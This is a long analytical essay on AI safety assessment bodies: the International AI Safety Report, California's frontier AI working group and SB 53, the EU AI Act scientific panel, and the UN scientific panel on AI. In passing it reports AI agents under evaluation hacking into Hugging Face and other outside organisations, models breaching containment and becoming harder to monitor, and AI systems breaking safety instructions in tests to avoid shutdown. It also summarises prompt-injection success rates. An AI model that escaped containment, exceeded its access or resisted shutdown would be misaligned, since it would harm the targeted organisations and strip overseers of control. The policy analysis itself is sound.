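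A sentence can therefore stay in the report even if a government's nominee objects to it, unlike in an IPCC summary. In the foreword to the interim version, Bengio writes that the panel helped set the report's scope at the start and later commented on the full draft, so governments had some influence on the questions it covered. He also stresses that the British government agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

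The nominees have varied widely in how closely they work with policymakers. For the 2025 edition, France nominated its national coordinator for AI, the United States an official at the Department of Commerce, Japan a member of the Sony Group, and Brazil a university computer scientist. An official who has read the drafts can brief a minister the day the report comes out, but a professor may have no one in government to brief. If IPCC approval speeds up uptake by educating officials, as Ripert believed, this panel can have the same effect only in countries that sent an official or someone a minister listens to.

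Because the writers don't need unanimity, they can publish disagreements instead of hiding them in vague wording. For example, the 2026 edition cites a pilot study of the chance that AI progress will soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among generalist forecasters with strong records. An approval meeting might have settled on "possible", which would have given a finance ministry much less information.

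The report also uses evidence that no journal has reviewed, including preprints and companies' own technical papers. It marks a reference with an asterisk if an AI company published it, or if at least half of a preprint's authors work for one. The asterisks are useful because some findings rest heavily on what companies choose to report. For example, the second Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) charts developers' own figures on "prompt injection", which means giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Attackers became less successful, but with ten attempts they still succeeded about half the time. A reader who notices the asterisk knows to be careful, but can't tell whether a company tested its model gently or left out a bad result.

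None of the editions recommends specific policies. This makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to nominate people to the same panel, but it leaves officials with more to work out. The ozone panels addressed this problem by estimating the effects of each option, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remain limited for most risks, and that nobody knows whether current safeguards will work on more capable systems. They instead offer four scenarios for 2030, prepared with the OECD, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress. A government can use these to see what it might have to prepare for, but not to estimate how much a particular law would help.

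### What the 2026 edition found

The second edition runs to about 155 pages before the references, roughly a third shorter than the first, and covers evidence published before December 2025. It found that general-purpose AI had continued to improve, especially in mathematics, coding and working without supervision, though systems that did well on hard problems still failed at some easy ones. At least 700 million people were using leading systems every week. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI,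 such as writing. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, although most such measures were still voluntary. The report favoured using several safeguards in layers because no single one was reliable.

### How fast the findings aged

The 2025 edition was partly out of date when it was published. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note about these results at the front. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including him, had recently thought out of reach. He asked people to read the risk assessments knowing that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote them.

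The Key Updates exist because a note from the chair can report recent developments only once per edition. In the foreword to the first update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Bengio writes that AI moves too quickly for a single yearly publication. For instance, AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in July 2025. The update reported this in October, three months later, while readers of the full editions would have waited seven months, until February.

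A full edition can tell policymakers little more than the short update before it. In October, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best AI systems could complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a person more than two hours, up from 18 minutes within a year. The February edition, despite its length and many reviewers, gave almost the same figure, just over two hours. But the UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of such tasks, which implies growth of between 50% and 100% in the roughly four months between the two publications.

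Forecasts can go out of date faster than measurements. The 2026 edition includes experts' predictions for FrontierMath, the test of mathematical reasoning. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI would correctly answer 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. By July 2026 the UN panel was reporting a best score of 88%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, but AI seems to have passed the level forecast for 2030 within about five months of the report's publication. Forecasts have to be collected before an assessment can report them, so they are already some months old when it is published. More frequent updates would help only if somebody also repeated the surveys.

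The finding on loss of control was the one most likely to have misled a minister. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models. In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, announced a brief on the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

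The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because they use different definitions of loss of control. In the February edition, it means AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. People did stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the February finding may still have been right by that definition. The UN panel's definition is broader and requires only that humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop a system. But a busy official would probably have taken the February sentence to mean that the problem was years away, and seven months later the same scientist was warning about a real case.

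The 2026 edition's warnings about unreliable safety tests, and about how little outsiders know of companies' internal systems, have lasted better because they don't depend on a particular score. An official reading the February edition late in 2026 should trust its explanations more than its numbers.

### Tone, scope and membership

Ireland's nominee to the advisory panel, Ciarán Seoighe, dissented from the interim version because he considered its tone too negative. Bengio set aside a page near the end for "differing views", whereas the IPCC would have kept negotiating the wording. The complaint is partly about the mandate, since governments had asked for a review of risks, and the interim version does not try to assess the benefits of AI fully. Tone still matters, because an official who thinks the writers are alarmist may discount their evidence.

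*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition, objects that the report discusses mainly technical solutions. The paper comes from the tradition of system safety, in which engineers trace accidents to the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations. It argues that reliability and safety are related but different. If a chatbot gives nurses the right dose 99 times out of 100, that figure measures its reliability, but the patients' safety also depends on whether someone at the hospital checks the answers.

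The criticism of the first edition is fair, at least about its emphasis. Its chapter on solutions is called "Technical approaches to risk management", although it includes a section on societal challenges. The second edition's chapter is called "Risk management" and has sections on institutional obstacles and on helping society withstand AI-related harms, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the critics prompted the change.

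The second edition is narrower in other ways. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier, and leaves the broader effects to the UN panel and others. This makes sense for a small team that is always short of time, and it suits governments worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons. It may suit other governments less. The report estimates that probably fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that for India and other developing countries AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power is essential too. Frontier risks can reach countries that hardly use AI, since a hacker can attack a hospital anywhere, but a correct assessment of those risks can still omit the question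 a particular government most wants answered.

Pouget and colleagues doubted in 2024 that one institution could be both quick and inclusive, and the advisory panel illustrates the problem. The panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from 29 countries, about 15% of the UN's members, including three countries in Africa and three in Latin America. The range of reviewers has grown, however. For the interim version, the secretariat thanked five organisations, all British. By 2026 the civil society reviewers included groups from Africa, India, Israel and New Zealand. Comments from such groups may well improve the report, but they don't give governments without a nominee a reason to regard it as their own.

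### The United States declines

The 2025 advisory panel had nominees from 30 countries, and the second Key Update still gave that number in November 2025. The abstract of the 2026 edition lists 29, and the missing country is the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based.

When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the American government had declined to sign the final version, though he said it had commented on earlier drafts. He did not say that the content was the reason, and the Department of Commerce, whose official had sat on the panel in 2024 and 2025, did not respond to a request for comment. The United States had also left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so it may have been avoiding international commitments in general. Bengio reacted mildly, and thought that the more consensus there was around the world, the better.

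The refusal showed an advantage of not requiring governments' approval. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, an American objection could have delayed the summary for months. Bengio and colleagues published on time, two weeks before the Delhi summit, and China's nominee stayed on the panel. But governments that have not approved the findings, including the 29 that sent nominees, can ignore them without contradicting themselves. The American refusal therefore weakened the report's authority less than losing a major member would weaken the IPCC's, which rests partly on governments' approval.

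The United States was still worried about frontier AI after it declined to back an international assessment, and five months later it was intervening in individual product launches. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic, another leading AI company, to restrict access to two of its models because of their cyberattack capabilities.

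### What governments have done with it

Ministers have seen the report. The interim version went to the Seoul summit, and PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the latest findings would inform discussions in Delhi. British, French, Indian and South Korean ministers have written forewords. Australia's industry department presents the 2026 edition on its website and names the Australian who sat on the panel. These examples suggest that governments are paying attention to the report, but they don't show that it has changed policy. Better evidence would be a law or negotiating position that changed because of one of its findings.

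The report has had some effect on how people discuss AI risk. A few months after the 2026 edition, the UN panel also wrote about the "evidence dilemma", but Bengio helps lead both groups, so this doesn't show that the idea has spread far. The report's use of "systemic risks" has not caught on in the same way. In the 2026 edition, the term means risks from the widespread use of AI across society, such as changes in the job market. The European Union's AI Act uses it for the danger of large-scale harm from the most powerful models, so European officials who read both documents have to remember which meaning applies.

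The report's influence is hard to trace partly because no scheduled decision depends on it. The AI summits have fixed dates, like the Montreal Protocol's reviews, but the governments attending have no binding limits to tighten. A late AI report would therefore miss only a conference and perhaps some newspaper coverage, whereas a late ozone report would have missed a vote.

The report is also too general for some decisions. When American officials wanted to know whether GPT-5.6 was safe to release, they needed tests of GPT-5.6. The IPBES assessment of pollinators was likewise too general for insecticide regulators. A synthesis is better suited to people writing general rules, who have to know which kinds of risk are real, which safeguards work and what companies already do. The report came too late for the AI Act itself, since European negotiators reached a political agreement in December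 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit and five months before the interim version. But they left many details for a later code of practice, and the experts drafting that code had a report to use.

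## California and the European Union: expert groups tied to one lawmaker

The clearest case of the International AI Safety Report influencing a law is in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier AI and asked a group of scholars for advice. They took much of their account of the technology from Bengio's 2025 edition, and a year after the veto Newsom signed a law that followed much of their advice. The European Union passed its AI Act first and then appointed experts to help enforce it. Each group advises an authority that can act alone, so neither group has to persuade a conference of governments.

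### A veto and a request for evidence

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the vetoed bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological weapon attack. They would also have had to publish safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents.

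Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a system for anything risky. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wrote that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this phrase as typical of the time. It also quotes a letter from several of California's members of Congress, who saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties.

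That same month Newsom asked three scholars to lead a working group: Li Fei-Fei, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. With twenty colleagues they published a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. They finished in less than nine months, partly because they could "build directly upon" the international report's findings on what AI can do and which risks have good evidence behind them. Bengio was one of the draft's reviewers.

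Even so, the final version notes that evidence of models helping novices towards biological or chemical weapons had grown since March, while the text was being revised.

### The argument from history

The working group took no position on any particular bill, but it argued that California had a policy window and that such windows close. It used three historical examples to show why early choices matter.

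Its first case is the internet. The US Defense Department built the network for a small community whose members trusted one another, and the designers did little to protect it from misuse. Researchers were already worried, and a 1976 article counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses were still there when the internet became a commercial network that far more people depended on.

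Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Cigarette companies confirmed it in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet stating that smoking "may be hazardous", the wording the industry had lobbied for. Federal rules then overrode stronger efforts by the states. The oil industry also told the public that the science was unsettled, although a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute had linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming quite accurately. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessment could have given governments the evidence they needed to make better decisions.

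Only the internet case clearly shows an early choice becoming hard to reverse, as Collingridge described. In the other two, the problem was that companies hid what they knew and then lobbied against regulation. The oil example is also less encouraging than the working group suggests, because governments have had independent climate assessments since 1990 and emissions kept rising. The group's brief example of seat belts suggests that late regulation can work. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959 and the United States didn't require belts in new cars until 1968, but the rule still worked because people replace their cars. The working group answers that AI changes many times faster than cars did, which is true, but this makes its argument depend more on the speed of AI than on history.

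The group looked at industries where regulators acted too late and at a few where regulation succeeded, but not at any where an early rule did harm. So its examples best support a narrower claim, that governments should find out early what companies know and have somebody independent check it. Most of its recommendations follow from that claim.

### How much of SB 53 came from the experts

Newsom signed the new law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener also wrote this bill. The table shows the working group's advice between his two bills.

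| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group's advice | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety information | Publish a safety plan, with redactions | Publish safety and security practices and test results | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | Say how far outside evaluators took part |
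| Whistleblowers | Protect employees and contractors | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Protect employees who manage the gravest risks, including when they report dangers that break no law |
| Incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Require reports from developers and invite them from users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public can report too |
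| Who must comply | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Match the threshold to the rule's purpose and keep it easy to update | Developers using over 10²⁶ calculations in training, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |

SB 53 matches the working group's recommendations most closely on incident reporting. The working group suggested starting with a short list of serious harms, so that officials would not be overwhelmed by trivial reports, and combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 does both. From 2027, the state's emergency office must also publish a yearly summary that does not name the companies, which is similar to the working group's proposal to share anonymous findings.

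SB 53's biggest omission is independent checking. The working group had argued that openness alone is not enough, because tobacco companies confused the public even when good studies were available. It wanted outsiders to evaluate models and noted that companies' terms of service often forbid such research, so a researcher who finds a flaw can lose access or face a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for protection, but SB 53 does not provide it. An earlier version of the bill required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. A company must describe any outside testing but does not have to arrange any.

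The legislature also left out most of the disclosures the working group wanted about where companies get their training data and who uses their models. The 14 leading developers in one transparency index had scored an average of only 15% on disclosing who uses their models. California already had a law on training data, which may explain part of the omission. Lawmakers added fines of up to $1 million per violation and a plan for a public computing cluster, neither of which the working group had proposed.

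Much of SB 53 would probably have existed without the working group. Its whistleblower protections and computing cluster came from the vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener had put both into the new bill by the end of February 2025, before the group's draft report came out. SB 1047 also included published safety plans and incident reports, but Wiener added these to SB 53 only on 9 July, three weeks after the final report, and presented the change as carrying out the group's advice. Just over a week earlier, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which also reduced the political obstacles.

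The group's most important reader was Newsom. He had said that he wanted a law based on science and had chosen the scientists, which made it awkward to reject a bill that followed their advice. An international panel can rarely obtain that kind of legitimacy with a user. On the timing condition, set-up and drafting took less than nine months, and uptake took a little over three. It also helped that the bill no longer contained the duty of reasonable care, which AI companies had fought hard. Newsom might have signed such a mild bill without any expert advice.

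One of his original objections seems to have faded, since SB 53 still singles out the largest models, as SB 1047 did. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once it exists and measure its effect on society only after people use it. A rule that has to apply early therefore needs a crude measure such as computing power. SB 53 asks a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

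### Does asking for evidence cause delay?

The veto reflected a wider argument about how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI. In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Li and fifteen others had argued that any "highly committal" policy should address risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They also proposed a research programme to establish what AI adds to existing dangers.

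Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that a high standard of evidence can stop a government from ever getting that evidence. Researchers study what they can measure and what companies let them see. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Unprecedented harms leave no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster, which was part of the reason engineers neglected safety warnings before the tenth launch.

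They also think that companies gain from the delay. To make the point, they print three similar statements side by side without saying who wrote them: a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, a physicist's 1990 argument against climate action, and part of the 2024 letter by California's members of Congress. The resemblance shows that the argument is easy to abuse, but it doesn't settle whether the argument was wrong about AI, because a person who truthfully reports that evidence is thin will sound much like one who is hiding evidence. Tobacco companies had the evidence in their files, whereas nobody has shown that AI companies in 2024 had comparable proof of catastrophic risk.

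Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more concrete. The 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI businesses. They included Li, a co-founder of World Labs, and Percy Liang, a co-founder of Together.ai. An update that October acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Li later co-led the California working group and Liang was a senior adviser to it, and its report's title page lists both under Stanford alone. A group that warned so strongly about hidden commercial interests should have listed its own, though the omission does not make its advice wrong, and a company trying to avoid scrutiny would hardly have written it.

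The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since these produce the missing evidence and usually cost little. They list 15 process measures, including reports on risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

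The California working group, with Bommasani as a lead writer, recommended several of the same measures a few months later and also cited the tobacco and oil industries as warnings. It took a broader view of evidence than the veto message had, accepting simulations, historical comparisons and reasoning from theory. Its members point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that one would do terrible damage.

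California's experience partly supports each side. The call for evidence delayed regulation by one year, compared with decades for tobacco. Most of the provisions that the state permanently lost were substantive, most importantly the duty of reasonable care, and Casper and colleagues' own reasoning offers a respectable case for waiting on those. The veto was harmful because Newsom also rejected the process rules, which left California without compulsory safety plans and incident reports for a year in which, according to the working group itself, the evidence of danger grew.

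SB 53 also passed without the scientific consensus that Bommasani (2025) considers essential. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, he separates producing evidence, synthesising it and reaching consensus, and argues that no institution yet does the last of these for AI. He would give the job to NeurIPS, the largest gathering of AI researchers, although he acknowledges its close ties to industry. In California, experts still disagreed over whether the gravest risks were months or decades away. Legislators could pass SB 53 anyway because it requires companies to report accidents, which they can do whichever group is right. Legislators would find it much harder to write a duty to withhold dangerous models without knowing which ones those are.

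It is too early to say how much evidence the law will produce. Casper and colleagues warn that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because a written warning can lose the company a lawsuit. Compulsory documents are meant to overcome this, but a cautious company can comply by writing a bland document, which independent audits would have made harder.

### Europe's sixty experts

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of their 15 measures and partly adopted five more, while the United States had fully adopted one. Europe's AI Act also provides for a permanent scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. California's working group finished when it delivered its advice, so the state would have to assemble another to get an update.

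The panel took much longer to set up. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission published the panel's detailed rules the following March. It invited applications from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, 22 months after the Act came into force. By then, other experts had written the code of practice that explains how developers can comply, and developers had been subject to the Act's obligations for ten months. The panel came too late to help shape these rules, but it was in place two months before the Commission gained the power to enforce the obligations, just in time for the first disputes about them.

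Some of the delay came from the effort to make the panel both representative and independent. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that each member state must have one to three experts on the panel, and at least 80% of the members must come from the EU and a few neighbouring countries. Members publish their interests and serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Most of those appointed are academics.

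These rules are stricter than California's and the opposite of those for the ozone technology panel, which depended on engineers from the companies concerned. Independent experts are easier to trust but know less about what goes on inside OpenAI or Anthropic. The Act partly makes up for this by letting the panel ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if a third of the panel's members agree, though the AI Office may refuse.

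### What a qualified alert does

The panel's most distinctive power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The experts can issue one if they suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent abilities or impact.

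The procedure is short:

1. The members approve the alert by a simple majority, which means 31 votes if all 60 take part.
2. They send it to the AI Office with the developer's contact details, the relevant facts and their reasons.
3. The Commission, through the AI Office, can then demand information, evaluate the model and request changes.
4. It can also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which obliges the developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

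An alert pressures the Commission but does not compel it to act against the developer, since the Act leaves the third and fourth steps to its discretion. Officials who ignored a majority of their own appointed scientists would find it hard to explain themselves if the model later did harm. The Commission can also investigate without an alert. The experts do not have to wait for a scheduled assessment to issue one, and they need only a majority, not the consensus that the IPCC requires.

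Serious incidents came within weeks of the panel's appointment. Besides the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic agents under test hacked into outside organisations that summer. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October, and the experts then contributed questions for its formal requests to the two companies. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

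The panel therefore influenced an official action within about six weeks of that meeting, without publishing anything. If an assessment had been started when the first incident occurred, its organizers would still have been recruiting authors. The panel could move this quickly because its experts already had a mandate, a chair and an official waiting for their questions.

They have apparently not needed an alert so far. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions none. The Commission would have learned little from an alert about these incidents, which had already made headlines around the world. The power to issue alerts would be more useful for a danger that specialists had noticed but officials had not.

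It is also somewhat unclear what the Commission could do next. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act exempts research and testing on models that a company has not yet put on the market, and lawmakers wrote that exemption assuming that a model in a laboratory stays there. California's SB 53 reaches somewhat further inside companies, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so agents that hack a company without hurting anyone may not qualify.

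The panel was still discussing the scope of its initial work on testing methods, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control when its members first met in person on 23 November. Members can propose further topics, which they settle in discussion with the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that critics had already complained in October about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In an open letter the following month, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about their own models, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The Act allows the panel's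 experts to carry out such evaluations themselves, but they need access to the models and the AI Office's agreement to begin.

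## The UN scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly has 193 member states and no power to regulate AI, whereas the European panel advises a regulator that can act on its advice the next day. The UN panel's 40 members report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and can issue shorter "thematic briefs" in between. By the end of September 2026 they had published a preliminary report and one brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

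### Seventeen months to a first meeting

Governments committed themselves to the panel in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that they adopted at a UN summit.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Governments adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the panel in resolution 79/325 |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the members |
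| 3 March 2026 | The panel meets for the first time |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | First thematic brief |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, in New York, for which the first full report is due |

It took 17 months to set up the panel, the same as for the IPCC and a little over half as long as for IPBES. Governments spent 11 of those months negotiating the mandate. Once the Assembly had appointed the members, they met within three weeks and published something four months later.

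The Assembly created the panel by consensus. The United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, shows that the United States called for a vote on a different text that day but not on this one. The United States objected six months later, when the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed the 40 members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote.

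The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate, though an agreed account of the risks could strengthen the case for rules. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, saying he or she had close links to Russian institutions and helped to run a state-owned bank.

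Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, because members serve in a personal capacity. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, lost its American nominee when the US government withdrew its support.

### What governments wanted from it

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he describes the bargaining over the panel. His bloc wanted governments to have a bigger part in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel through which they could guide its administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

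This is one side's account, but the official record is consistent with it. In August 2025 the European Union's speaker stressed that the EU had consistently put scientific independence first. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility", a phrase diplomats usually use when they have made concessions. Neither governments nor the UN signs off on the panel's findings.

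The UN panel offers a different kind of global representation from the one Bert Bolin wanted for the IPCC. Eight of its members come from African countries, whereas only three African countries had nominees on the advisory panel of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. But members serve in a personal capacity, so a Senegalese computer scientist on the panel does not commit Senegal to anything and may never speak to its ministers.

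Governments agreed more easily that technology companies should have no influence. They also wanted to limit the influence of the UN itself, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Oweke writes that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office and preferred to draw on several agencies. They only partly succeeded, since the secretariat includes people from two other UN agencies but that office now coordinates it.

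The panel's mandate covers AI only "in the non-military domain". This excludes autonomous weapons, the subject of many governments' most urgent questions, though cyberattacks are hard to classify as military or non-military.

The resolution hardly mentions procedure. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of governments decides how to prepare reports, settle disagreements and handle conflicts of interest. Negotiators for the AI panel could not agree on a full set of principles, so they adopted a vague text and left the rules to the panel's leaders. The panel is led by two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and up to three vice-chairs. Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on their procedures and publish them.

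Oweke considers this a heavy burden for 40 people who mostly meet online and do not know the UN well. It also saved a lot of time, since governments are still arguing over the rules of the new chemicals panel. But because the AI panel's rules are unpublished, it has little evidence to offer when critics question its independence, as several soon did.

The negotiators took speed seriously. Their first draft, from March 2025, already called for "timely and responsive outputs". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups report every six months, so that the annual report could build on their findings, and that they publish extra papers on urgent topics. The thematic briefs fill the role of those extra papers.

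### What the preliminary report found

The United Nations panel's preliminary report is about 45 pages long, excluding references, and covers seven subjects, including science and health, the economy, security, and human rights. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but few countries have much influence over it. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, and China has 15%. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI.

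The panel's strongest warning is about agents, AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The warning was timely, because the incident the panel later examined in September ran from May to July.

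For a country that will never train a frontier model, the most useful theme is probably that the benefits of AI depend on the conditions in which it is used. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease. The screening saved people's sight because a network of clinics was already there to treat them. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved maths practice results by 48% and a tutoring system that gave hints improved them by 127%. In a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring system reduced this harm. Language also matters, since translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which at least seven million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia.

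The panel's members said they do not know whether AI's gains on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth. In one forecast, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in a scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply.

The evidence on jobs is just as unsettled. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the effects of the same technology depend on a country's institutions. That may be right, but comparing young Americans with Danish workers in general can't establish it. The panel also found that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs to use biological and chemical weapons, but it could not say how large the danger is.

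For a UN body, the most awkward gap in the evidence is that research on the effects of AI comes mainly from rich, English-speaking countries and from large firms. The panel warns that policies based on this research may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Reviews of existing research cannot fill this gap until someone does the missing studies.

The report shows signs of haste. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945, while the chapter on the economy gives the year as 1940 and specifies that the figure is for the United States. The members also state their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where they presumably meant "unanimous". These slips are harmless, but a second round of review would probably have caught them, and might have caught larger ones too.

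The panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. It mostly does so, but it calls a UN-based forum for talks with AI developers a "promising option" and says that Guterres's proposed global AI fund may help poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* accepts the panel's warning about concentration but doubts the remedy, because a country can pay for its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models. The forum and the fund may both be good ideas, but governments that wanted a panel independent of the UN may have been surprised that it recommended UN projects, however mildly.

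### Five days before Geneva

Governments had five days between the report's publication and the opening of the Global Dialogue. The panel had briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, which gave delegates some preparation, but few ministries can turn a report into a negotiating position in under a week.

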